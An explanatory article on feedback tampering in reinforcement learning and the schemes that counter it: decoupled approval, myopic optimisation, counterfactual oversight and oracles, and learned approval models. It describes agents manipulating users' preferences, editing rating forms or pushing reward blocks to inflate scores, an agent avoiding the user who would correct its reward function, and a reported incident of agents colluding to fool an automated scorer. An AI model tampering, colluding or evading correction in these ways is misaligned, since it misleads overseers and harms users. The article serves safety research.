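# Decoupled approval and counterfactual feedback with a learned approval model

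## How an agent can corrupt the feedback it learns from

Decoupled approval is a method of training AI agents in which an evaluator scores an action drawn separately from the one the agent carries out. Researchers at DeepMind proposed it in 2020 to counter *tampering*, which is behaviour that changes the process producing an agent's feedback, so that the learning algorithm receives different scores from the ones the evaluator gave. The method is designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error and its designers convey what they want mainly through feedback. An agent that can alter this feedback may become very good at something its designers did not ask for.

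### Reward and approval

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent is in some *state* and picks an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to make high-scoring actions more probable, so the agent's behaviour is learned rather than written in advance.

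The usual score is the *reward*, a number that rates only the present moment. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of present and future rewards. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, as the weight of future rewards relative to immediate ones. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps ahead counts as 8.1 now. Training can therefore favour a poor reward now in exchange for better ones later, and the algorithm learns these trade-offs from what followed earlier actions.

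*Approval* is a score for how good an action is in a given state, taking its long-term consequences into account. Suppose an automated assistant spends a morning sorting its user's tax papers. The reward for that morning may be close to zero, since the user is not yet any happier. Her approval of the same action can be high, because she knows it will make the filing deadline easier. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) require only that approval scores follow the human's preferences, so if she prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in state s, a₁ must get the higher score. The scores need not estimate any future sum of rewards.

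Approval already takes the future into account, so an agent can maximise it one step at a time. This is *myopic optimisation*, which means choosing each action for its immediate score, or setting γ to zero. An agent trained this way on plain rewards would never sort the tax papers. With approval, the method can work well if the evaluator knows the environment well enough that taking the most approved action at every step leads to the best total outcome. Uesato and colleagues assume this in their theory. It is a strong assumption, because the evaluator must supply the foresight that ordinary training gets from experience.

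### What counts as tampering

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the companion paper by the same group, also uses the assistant as its running example. If the designers regularly ask the user how satisfied she is and train the assistant to raise her ratings, it can do so by being useful. It can also steer her towards addictive games, which make her preferences easier to predict and so easier to satisfy. She would not have endorsed this at the outset. In 2020, it was uncertain how far software could influence people in this way. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which recommendation algorithms shifted users' stated enjoyment of films and jokes, but note that most large studies of recommenders and political polarisation had found mild effects in both directions.

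The user's later ratings in the example are sincere and nobody has forged them, so it is unclear whether they count as corrupted. Kumar and colleagues resolve this by using her preferences before any manipulation as the standard. *True feedback* is what an evaluator with those preferences would give, and *observed feedback* is what reaches the learning algorithm. By this definition, the shift in her tastes corrupts the feedback just as a doctored rating form would. Both have the same effect on the learning algorithm if they produce the same ratings.

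Tampering is one form of *reward hacking*, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes as achieving high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. Another form, which Kumar and colleagues call gaming, involves no interference. Imagine an AI that manages an economy and gets its reward from official indicators. It may game the indicators by neglecting everything they leave out, in which case the figures are accurate but the designers chose a bad target. Or it may tamper with them by influencing the survey methods, so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) had already drawn this distinction. It matters in practice because a scheme that stops an agent from profiting by interfering with its scores does nothing about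 an evaluator who issues wrong scores in the first place.

An assistant may corrupt its feedback by accident while exploring. Kumar and colleagues say that an agent tampers if it produces more corruption overall than a baseline agent does. They do not try to determine whether a single case was accidental or deliberate.

### The corrupt feedback Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function f that gives the probabilities of the next state, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. In the standard MDP, the reward always reaches the agent intact, whatever the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) dropped that guarantee by separating the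 true reward from the reward the agent observes. Kumar and colleagues then extended the model from rewards to feedback of any kind and let the agent make queries. Their *corrupt feedback MDP* adds a set of possible queries, a set of possible answers and a corruption function c to the standard MDP.

One time step runs as follows when the feedback is approval.

1. The agent observes the state s. It carries out an action a, the *taken action*, and submits a query k. The query is itself the name of an action, the *query action*, and asks how good k would be in state s.
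2. The evaluator issues the true feedback δ(s, k).
3. The world moves to a new state s′, which depends on s and on the taken action a.
4. The learning algorithm receives the observed feedback c(s′, k, δ(s, k)).

If nothing has disturbed the process, c returns δ(s, k) unchanged. The taken action affects c only through s′, which includes the user's state of mind, the rating form and whatever machinery carries the score. Because the algorithm reads the score after the state has changed to s′, an action can affect the feedback for the same step in which the agent takes it.

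In this model, the reward function r defines the task and is used to judge the agent's performance. The agent's designer chooses the feedback function δ, which might collect satisfaction ratings, demonstrations or approval. This distinction answers the common objection that a tampering agent has only done as instructed. In a forum post announcing the two 2020 papers, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues argued that the reply "but the agent maximized its given reward function" typically assumes the wrong framing. The agent maximised the observed feedback rather than what the designers had specified.

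Some limit on c is necessary, because no algorithm can learn under arbitrary corruption. If c overwrote every answer with the same constant, the scores would carry no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore concentrate on *query-independent corruption* of an additive kind:

c(s′, k, d) = d + b(s′)

Here d is the true score and b(s′) is a fixed offset for the state the agent has reached. The formula covers a button that adds ten points to every answer, but not an assistant that persuades its user to value games and so raises only her scores for games. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is too strong for many real settings, but it makes the problem with ordinary training easy to see.

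### Why ordinary training learns to tamper

In ordinary training the agent gets feedback on what it has just done, so the query action is the taken action: k = a. With additive corruption the score that arrives is δ(s, a) + b(s′), and the policy that maximises it myopically is

π(s) = argmax over a of { δ(s, a) + E[b(s′) | s, a] }

where E[b(s′) | s, a] is the average offset that follows from taking a in s. The learning algorithm has no means of telling the two terms apart. It reinforces an action for being good and for inflating the score, in whatever mixture the two come.

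In an invented example, the assistant can either draft a report, for which the user's true approval is 8, or recommend an addictive game, for which it is 3. The game has a 60 per cent chance of putting the user in a state of mind that raises every rating she gives by 10 points. The report has no such effect. On average the game scores 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 9 and the report scores 8, so training pushes the policy towards the game, even though every rating of the game includes the user's low true approval of it.

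Uesato and colleagues prove the general version. Let a* be the action the evaluator most approves of and a′ another action that makes some corrupted state more likely, by an amount q. If L is the offset in that state and there is no corruption anywhere else, a′ wins as soon as

L > (δ(s, a*) − δ(s, a′)) / q

In the example the threshold is 5/0.6, or about 8.3. A firmer "no" from the evaluator raises the threshold, but for any gap in true approval and any q, however small, a large enough offset overturns the evaluator's ranking. The algorithm can reinforce tampering only after the agent tries it during training, so a rare or awkward form of tampering may go undiscovered for a long time, but a more capable agent will find more of these forms.

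Researchers say that the algorithm in this situation gives the agent an *incentive* to tamper. The word describes the behaviour that training tends to produce, not what the agent wants.

### What myopic optimisation removes

The calculation above covered only one step. When γ is greater than zero, gains from corruption in later steps also count, so preparing for it can become worthwhile. Suppose the assistant can pester the user for access to her rating form today, which earns it one point less than useful work, and then change the form's default answer tomorrow for a gain of ten points. With γ = 0.9, the plan is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 points, so ordinary training reinforces it. If γ is 0, only the immediate one-point loss counts, and training discourages the request for access.

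Farquhar and colleagues put this in general terms using control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity directly. An ordinary agent has control incentives over the present and all later states and rewards. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), combines γ = 0 with an evaluator who looks ahead. A myopic agent has control incentives over only the present state, reward and approval, because nothing later enters its objective. The proof follows almost directly from the definition.

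A myopic agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, for instance by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. In the corrupt feedback MDP, it can also corrupt the score through the state s′ that the action has just produced, because the score passes through that state. If the user has left her rating form open on the screen, the agent can raise its score within the same step by changing the default answer, and myopic training reinforces this as readily as any other training would. Uesato and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated 3D world, where their myopic agents took chances to tamper that lay along the route of the intended task but did not seek out others.

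Myopia may then be enough by itself where chances to corrupt the feedback lie far from anything a good policy would do. How often that holds depends on the task and on how much a single action contains. An agent that moves a cursor needs many steps to reach a rating form. One that issues instructions such as "reorganise the user's accounts" to a lower-level system can set off a long chain of events in one step, all within the short horizon. Uesato and colleagues expected real uses of approval to involve these larger actions, which are easier for people to judge, and gave that as a reason for wanting a further safeguard. Farquhar and colleagues point out another drawback of myopia, which is that agents trained this way will not learn excellent strategies that no evaluator understands.

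In 2020, feedback tampering was a concern about future systems. Uesato and colleagues wrote that the same incentives might lead more capable systems to tamper even if current ones did not, and Kumar and colleagues thought that agents in many existing deployments could not reach their feedback. By July 2026, agents were interfering with their own evaluations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another worked together on ways to fool or tamper with the automated scorer. Because the scorer was part of an evaluation, the incident shows what such agents will attempt, but not that they learned to attempt it by tampering with training feedback.

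Decoupled approval targets the tampering incentive that myopia leaves in place, by asking the evaluator about actions the agent may not have taken. In the simplest version the evaluator is a person, but human judgements are costly, and a neural-network policy can need feedback on millions of steps. Farquhar and colleagues list a trained model among the possible sources of approval, and Uesato and colleagues used a trained network in place of a human throughout their 3D experiments. Such an *approval model* can give feedback at every step, including on actions whose consequences nobody has observed. It can also be wrong about those actions, which raises the question of how using a trained model affects the protection against tampering.

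## Choosing which action to ask about

An approval model can score any action in any state, so its designers must decide which actions it should score and when. Researchers have proposed at least six arrangements, mostly for human evaluators. The arrangements differ in how they keep an action from affecting its own score, and some are much easier to run with a trained model in place of the human.

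### Scoring an action before the agent takes it

The most direct way to stop an action from corrupting its own score is to score it before the agent takes it. In what Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval, the agent sends its supervisor a text description of the action it proposes and waits for her score before acting. For example, if an assistant proposes to change the default answer on its user's rating form, she scores the proposal while the form is still intact. The designers can also make the agent do nothing when the score is too low, which blocks some bad actions as well as discouraging them.

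Because the supervisor judges a description of the action, wording that makes a bad action sound good can raise its score before the agent takes it. Lasting damage from earlier steps can also distort her answers, although a myopic agent gains nothing from distorting later answers.

Uesato and colleagues describe this method only to explain their own, and call it impractical because a person would have to answer before every step. A trained approval model removes most of that delay, because it can score a proposal in a fraction of a second. The learning algorithm must still record the score before the action takes effect. The model's training data also need protection, because if people label past actions after the agent has influenced them, the model will learn to reproduce the corrupted ratings.

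### Drawing the query action independently

Decoupled approval allows the approval score to arrive after the agent has acted. The agent draws the taken action and the query action independently from the same policy, though the two draws may differ in how much they explore. The taken action may well corrupt the score, but the algorithm uses that score only to make the query action more or less probable.

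In the earlier example, the user's true approval was 8 for the report and 3 for the addictive game, and taking the game action had a 60 per cent chance of adding 10 points to every score. Suppose the policy picks each action half the time. The taken action then adds an average of 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 points, whichever action the query is about. Queries about the report average 11 points and queries about the game average 6, so the report still leads by 5, whereas the game led by 1 under coupled approval.

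Independent draws can still produce the same action twice. If a policy gives one action a probability of 95 per cent, that action is both taken and queried in about nine steps out of ten, so most queries are about the action the agent has just taken. This matters if corruption favours a particular query. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if taking it raises the score for queries about that same action.

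Suppose that taking the game always adds 10 points to the user's rating of games and changes nothing else. If the policy takes the game in 1 per cent of steps, only 1 per cent of the queries about the game are inflated, and its average score rises by 0.1. If the policy takes it half the time, its average score rises by 5, which brings it level with the report. Above that rate, training favours the game. Uesato and colleagues thought that decoupling might still protect against such actions while they remain rare, but left the proof to future work.

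Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, discussed the method in the Alignment Newsletter. He liked that the supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering. If the assistant asks about rewriting the file that holds its ratings, she only has to see that this would not help her. However, he pointed out that the protection starts only after the agent has tried a tampering action while exploring. In the 2020 experiments, a reset after each episode undid the damage. But an agent that rewrites the source code of its reward function may do permanent harm on the first attempt, and declining to reinforce the action afterwards does not repair it. Scoring proposed actions in advance, with the power to refuse them, could prevent that first attempt.

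### Real judgements for a small share of decisions

Decoupled approval is an instance of *approval direction*, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. An approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate most highly if she considered it at length. It therefore has to predict her ratings of many actions she will never consider.

Christiano's essay *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes how to get these predictions with very little human labour. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin. A human judges the decision only if the coin comes up heads, possibly long afterwards. In both cases the system acts on a trained model's prediction of what the human would say if the coin had come up heads. The occasional real judgements give the model something definite to predict.

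The coin's probability determines how many judgements people must make. At 1 per cent, one million steps require 10,000 judgements. If each takes two minutes, that is about 333 hours, or eight working weeks for one person. Judging every step would take her more than sixteen years. Christiano's example rate is 0.001 per cent, or ten judgements per million steps. Such a low rate suits only a model that can already predict people well from other information. For example, someone who has heard a colleague ask for care with some boxes can guess that she would object to a plan to drop them, even without having seen her reject one. A weaker model may have to learn mainly from the judgements. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, another copy of the essay, adds that overseers can reduce their errors by thinking longer about each decision.

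*Counterfactual oversight*, in the strict sense, means training only on judgements from cases in which the agent's behaviour could not influence the judge. Selecting cases by coin flip makes the judged decisions representative of all the others, provided that the system cannot predict the coin, but it does not rule out such influence. If the user gives her judgement a week after the assistant has acted, the assistant may have changed her tastes by then, and the model will learn to predict the changed user's ratings. To meet the strict definition, the designers must collect her judgement before the action takes effect or withhold the action in the cases they select. Christiano acknowledges that a flexible system would have many opportunities to exclude the human. Successful oversight must remove either those opportunities or the incentive to use them.

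### Scoring answers that nobody has read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built this isolation into the design of an *oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Their *counterfactual oracle* gives an answer o about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time. With a small probability, an *erasure event* then occurs. People never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real value and scores the answer against it. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

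R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², which is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore the value to expect if nobody reads the prediction. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the oracle gets no reward whenever it has readers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies and a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units. When the oracle's prediction was public, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, which would be self-fulfilling, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.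 The counterfactual oracle learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone saw them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its public predictions stayed inaccurate because they estimated what companies would earn if nobody saw the predictions.

The safeguard works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scorer. The scorer also needs a way to learn the truth after an erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone then tests the treatment. Users also should not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle's best answer would then depend on how people react to the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the influence the erasure was meant to remove. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the agent plans with, so users do not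 have to lose real answers.

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes Christiano's counterfactual oversight as a counterfactual oracle whose task is to imitate a human. For an agent that acts in the world, the equivalent of an erased answer is an action it selects but never carries out. An approval model could score such actions, but its scores would be subjective evaluations of what might have happened, whereas the original oracle learned from real outcomes.

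### Feedback about other states

Designers can also ask about situations instead of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a faulty sensor gives a high reading there, nothing the agent observes elsewhere contradicts it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proposes decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent in state s receives a reward observation for a randomly sampled state s′. This observation might come from a supervisor's careful evaluation of s′, an expert's choices, or stories that convey what people value.

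The agent can then compare observations of the same state made from different states. Suppose at most q states corrupt the observations the agent makes from them. The paper proves that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of the seven observations must be correct and therefore agree.

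This majority vote removes faults that depend on where the agent is when it gets the feedback, but it doesn't help if the supervisor misjudges s′ wherever the agent asks. The proof also assumes a finite number of states that the agent can always reach again. It guarantees that learning finishes, but learning may take too long to be practical, because the upper limit on the time rises with the cube of the number of states and exponentially with the time needed to cross the environment. An agent in a 3D world rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so a trained reward model would have to combine observations of similar states, and could pass on errors from one to another.

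### Planning with the current reward model

An agent that plans can get its answers from a simulation. In *current reward-function optimisation*, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with the reward function it has now. If Sₜ is the state and Θₜ is the reward function's settings at time t, an ordinary agent maximises the sum of future rewards R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while an agent using this method at time k maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). A plan to rewrite the reward function therefore doesn't score higher because of the rewards the new function would give. In the version that Uesato and colleagues describe, the designers use recorded data to train one model of how the world changes and another of the reward, then train the policy entirely inside these models.

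The agent may still have an incentive to stop its designers from correcting the function. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function favours rocks until the agent passes the user, who corrects the function. If the agent takes into account that a corrected function would change its later choices, its best plan is to avoid the user and gather rocks. If it plans as though the current function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. It passes her, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

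That result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. It also does not rule out tampering with the function's inputs, such as placing a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. The paper proposes separate remedies for input tampering.

The same paper describes a *counterfactual reward function*, which applies the idea behind counterfactual oversight to planning. The agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and then maximises that function. Manipulating the user brings no gain, because the agent's real behaviour does not change what would have happened under the harmless policy. However, the agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under that policy.

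### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | What the evaluator judges | When the answer comes | What the agent could still influence | Where a trained model enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop approval | The action the agent proposes | Before the agent acts | How the proposal sounds; later scores, through lasting changes | Can replace the human and so remove the wait |
| Decoupled approval | An action drawn independently from the same policy in the current state | After the agent acts | Scores for particular queries, through self-aggrandizing actions | Scores the query action |
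| Counterfactual oversight | A small random share of the agent's decisions | At any time, even long afterwards | The judge, if she answers after the action takes effect | Predicts her judgement at every decision |
| Counterfactual oracle | Answers that nobody has read | Once the real outcome is known | The automatic scorer, if it is open to manipulation | Could replace the scorer; the original had no trained judge |
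| Feedback about other states | A randomly sampled state | While the agent may be somewhere else | The feedback it receives in corrupt states | Can combine observations of similar states |
| Current reward-function optimisation | Simulated future states | During planning | The sensor inputs and the data used to train the models | Supplies the simulation and the scores |

With a human evaluator, counterfactual oversight is more practical, since human-in-the-loop and decoupled approval both need an answer at every step. Uesato and colleagues ran their agents for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could judge. With a trained model, an extra query takes very little effort, and most of the work is collecting the human labels that train the model. The designers then choose which actions people label and which actions the model scores during the agent's training. They could train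 an approval model on a random 1 per cent of decisions and then use it to answer the queries of decoupled approval. The number of labels may be manageable in simple tasks. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier agents that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

Asking about the current state keeps the queries relevant to situations the agent actually meets. Uesato and colleagues expected this to make learning more efficient than feedback on random states, many of which the agent may never visit. But queries about the current state cover rare events poorly. An action that the agent chooses once in 10,000 steps would appear about once among 10,000 randomly selected judgements, and almost certainly not among ten. If that action is a form of tampering, the approval model has little basis for scoring it. Planning in a simulation can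 reach rare situations deliberately, but its accuracy is limited by the learned model of the world.

The evidence for the schemes is very uneven. None of the works discussed here tests counterfactual oversight or a counterfactual oracle on a deep reinforcement learning agent with a trained evaluator. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small prediction network and scored it automatically against known profits. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano to study his approach, but describes only planned research and no results. Uesato and colleagues believed their 2020 study was the first to examine tampering incentives with neural-network policies. The case for the two counterfactual schemes therefore rests on argument. It is still unknown how often their trained predictors would fail and whether an agent would learn to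 exploit the failures.

Decoupled approval has been easier to try out, but it is harder for the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues point out that a supervisor who scores an untaken action must imagine what it would have led to. Human-in-the-loop approval has the same difficulty, because she answers before the action is taken. Christiano's scheme could avoid this by letting her judge a decision after seeing its results, but the results could then influence her judgement. An approval model can score actions for her, but it will need training data from which it can learn what untaken actions would have led to.

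## Training a model that can judge untaken actions

The approval model in the 2020 DeepMind experiments learned from rewards that nothing could corrupt, and a real designer would not have such rewards. Other researchers trained similar models on human judgements, first of what an agent had just done and later of simulated behaviour. The source of the data largely determines which untaken actions a model can score reliably.

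### A network trained on secure rewards

Uesato and colleagues used a *Q-network* as their evaluator. For each action a available in a state s, a Q-network outputs a number, Q(s, a), that estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. In the basic training method, after each action, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the reward received plus the discount factor γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. With γ = 0.9, if the reward is 1 and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 10, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Because the agent tries different actions in similar states over many episodes, the network can also estimate the value of actions the agent does not take on a particular occasion.

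The researchers first trained an ordinary agent on a version of each task in which the true reward went straight to the learning algorithm. They then used this agent's Q-network to score other agents. For a query action k in state s, the approval score was

δ(s, k) = Q(s, k) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a)

where |A| is the number of available actions. The score is therefore the Q-value of the query action minus the plain average over all actions.

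In an invented example, an avatar collects apples in a room where the gap between two blocks stores the approval score. The learning algorithm reads the score from the blocks, so pushing either block corrupts the score. The avatar has four actions, whose Q-values average 9.

| Action | Q-value | Approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Walk towards the nearest apple | 12 | +3 |
| Turn left | 10 | +1 |
| Push a block | 9 | 0 |
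| Stand still | 5 | −4 |

Subtracting the average removes the part of the value that comes from being in a good state, while preserving the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them. If extra apples nearby raised all four Q-values by 7, the approval scores would stay the same. Pushing a block gets a middling score because it delays the avatar slightly and the true reward does not depend on the blocks.

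This set-up assumes away the designer's main difficulty, which is getting a secure reward. A designer who had one could train the agent on it directly and would not need approval. The Q-network can also perform the task without a new agent, if a program takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The experiments therefore test only whether a new agent can learn from a competent evaluator when the agent can corrupt the channel that carries the scores.

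For that question, the Q-network is a reasonable stand-in. Kumar and colleagues let designers put any knowledge they like into the source of the feedback, even the optimal policy, but not into the agent. They meant this to reflect that people know their own preferences, while agents must learn them through feedback. However, the Q-network also contains good estimates of what each action leads to, which a human supervisor may not have. Uesato and colleagues note that real tasks with no programmed reward would need human evaluation in place of the network.

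### Models of a human trainer's feedback

Researchers had been training models on human approval since 2008, when W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In TAMER, a person watches an agent and gives it positive or negative scores. A model learns to predict the person's score for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. The agent is therefore myopically optimising a learned approval model, but the person scores only actions the agent has taken.

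The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which could not cope with raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. They first trained part of the network to compress two game screens, or 51,200 numbers, into 100 numbers, using screens from random play. During the human training, the algorithm adjusted only the remaining layers, which had one output for each of the game's four actions. It minimised the error

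w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where h is the trainer's score, Ĥ(s, a) is the model's prediction and w is a weight. People react with a delay, so w was above zero only for actions between 0.2 and 4 seconds before the score. The algorithm also stored the scores and learned from each one repeatedly.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 scores. After seven minutes, the average agent bowled better than the average trainer, and six of the nine trainers ended with an agent that beat them. Standard deep reinforcement learning had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Another nine people tested the original TAMER on the same game, and it learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

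The result shows that a small approval model can learn a simple task from very few labels. But Bowling is easy to judge. Warnell and colleagues noticed that trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen before giving a score, usually two to four seconds after the important action, so they were rating visible outcomes. Someone asked to judge a throw that the agent did not make would have no outcome to look at.

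The COACH algorithm (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the same kind of feedback, but adjusts the policy directly with each human score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) used it to teach a small robot five behaviours in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended it to neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, and their agents learned simple tasks in the 3D game Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. Neither version trains a model of the feedback, so COACH cannot answer a query in the trainer's absence. The Minecraft result is evidence that people can train agents quickly, but not that an approval model can learn quickly.

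Uesato and colleagues cite another algorithm called COACH, which Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar published in 2015. Its users correct the agent's actions instead of rating them. The algorithm learns to predict the human's feedback, but according to *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), it uses the prediction only to set the size of each correction to the policy.

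### Judgements of behaviour that never happened

People find it easier to judge an untaken action if they can watch a simulation of its consequences. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method based on this idea, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

1. The designers record behaviour in the real environment and train a model to predict how the environment changes. Reddy and colleagues used random behaviour for this.
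2. A program uses the model to compose short sequences of imagined behaviour. It looks for sequences with the highest predicted reward, the lowest predicted reward, the most disagreement among several reward networks, and the least resemblance to anything already labelled.
3. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The reward networks retrain on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2 until the user is satisfied.
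5. The agent enters the real environment and plans its actions with the two learned models.

The predicted reward is an average of the three labels' fixed values, weighted by the probability the networks give each label. In a simple navigation task, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with a 70 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe would score 0.7 − 1 = −0.3.

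In this task, the agent had to reach a goal area and avoid a trap. The starting examples moved up and to the right towards the goal, and at first the networks predicted that continuing past the goal would also be good. An agent trained on those predictions would have overshot. When the program searched for behaviour with high predicted rewards, it produced this overshooting, and the user labelled it "neutral", which corrected the networks before the agent had acted. The final networks identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents whose training labels covered only real behaviour failed 75 per cent of the time.

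These numbers come from favourable conditions. The users were programs that gave correct labels, and Reddy and colleagues started the agent's test next to a trap that was far from its starting point in training. When the agent started the test where it had started training, ReQueST did no better than labelling real behaviour, and sometimes did worse.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the method with paid human workers and a 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Twenty people spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world and produced about 15,000 recordings for the predictive model. Judging took only ten hours, in two rounds. In the first, which took eight hours, a worker watched 500 short simulated clips and drew a curve for each one, showing how high the reward should be at every moment. The second took two hours and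 covered 200 clips that the program had chosen for their very high or very low predicted rewards. The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves.

In one version of the world, the agent could fall off the edge. It ate two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, and all of those falls were mistakes by the people exploring. The standard agent learned to eat all three apples, but fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

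Another version, based on a design by Kumar and colleagues, sent the reward through two movable blocks. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and barely did the task. Only the ReQueST agent could collect apples. This could be because the workers had drawn negative rewards near the blocks, or because the agent took its rewards from the learned model and so gained nothing by moving the blocks.

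Neither study trained an approval model in the strict sense. People rated moments in a sequence, and the agent worked out long-term consequences by planning ahead. But the studies show that people can give useful feedback on events that never happened, once someone has collected enough data to simulate them convincingly.

### Whether the model should penalise tampering

In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used a *tampering-agnostic* evaluator, which is not designed to give tampering a low score. They chose this because real evaluators will often fail to recognise tampering. In the invented example, pushing a block scores 0, well above standing still.

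A designer could instead train the evaluator to penalise tampering. If a penalty lowered the Q-value of pushing a block from 9 to 1, the average Q-value would fall to 7 and the push would score −6. The penalty helps even under coupled approval, because a push would always have to add more than 11 points to the observed score to beat walking to the apple, up from more than 3 without the penalty.

However, the penalty has to come from somewhere. For a second task, Uesato and colleagues calculated it by comparing the true reward with the observed one, which is possible only in a simulation. Even agents with coupled approval rarely tampered in that task, so it is hard to see what decoupling added. In the apple world, the workers supplied a penalty without this comparison because they could see when the agent was close to a block. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to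 tamper that people cannot recognise. A model trained on human labels would then miss this tampering too.

### The best policy or the current one

The value of an action depends on what the agent does next. Q*(s, a) is its value if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and Qπ(s, a) is its value if the agent keeps following its current policy π. The two can rank actions differently.

Suppose an assistant can file its user's tax return or draft it for her to review. Filing is worth 10 if the assistant then checks every figure, but only 2 if it skips the check. Drafting is worth 8 either way. An evaluator that uses Q* scores filing higher, at 10 against 8. If the assistant currently skips the check half the time, filing is worth 6 on average, so an evaluator that uses Qπ scores drafting higher. The two evaluators will agree if the assistant learns to check reliably. If it never does, scores based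 on Q* will keep favouring filing, the worse choice.

The Q-network in the 2020 experiments approximates Q*. Uesato and colleagues write that approval should ideally approximate Qπ instead, so that training concentrates on the errors that most hurt this particular agent's performance. But the scores would then have to change with the policy, and the researchers thought people might find it unnatural to give feedback this way. They left the question to future work.

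Some evidence suggests that people already adjust their scores to the learner. MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The dog's movements were fixed in advance. In its third attempt, it always took a safe but indirect route, and participants rated the first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 among participants who had twice watched the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares, −18.3 among those who had already seen the indirect route, and −10.8 among those who had seen the best route.

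MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that human feedback resembles the *advantage*:

Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

where Vπ(s) is the average value of the state under the current policy. The experiment fits this description, but it also fits a simpler one in which people compare each attempt with the last. It shows that people's reference point moves as the learner changes, not that they can estimate Qπ.

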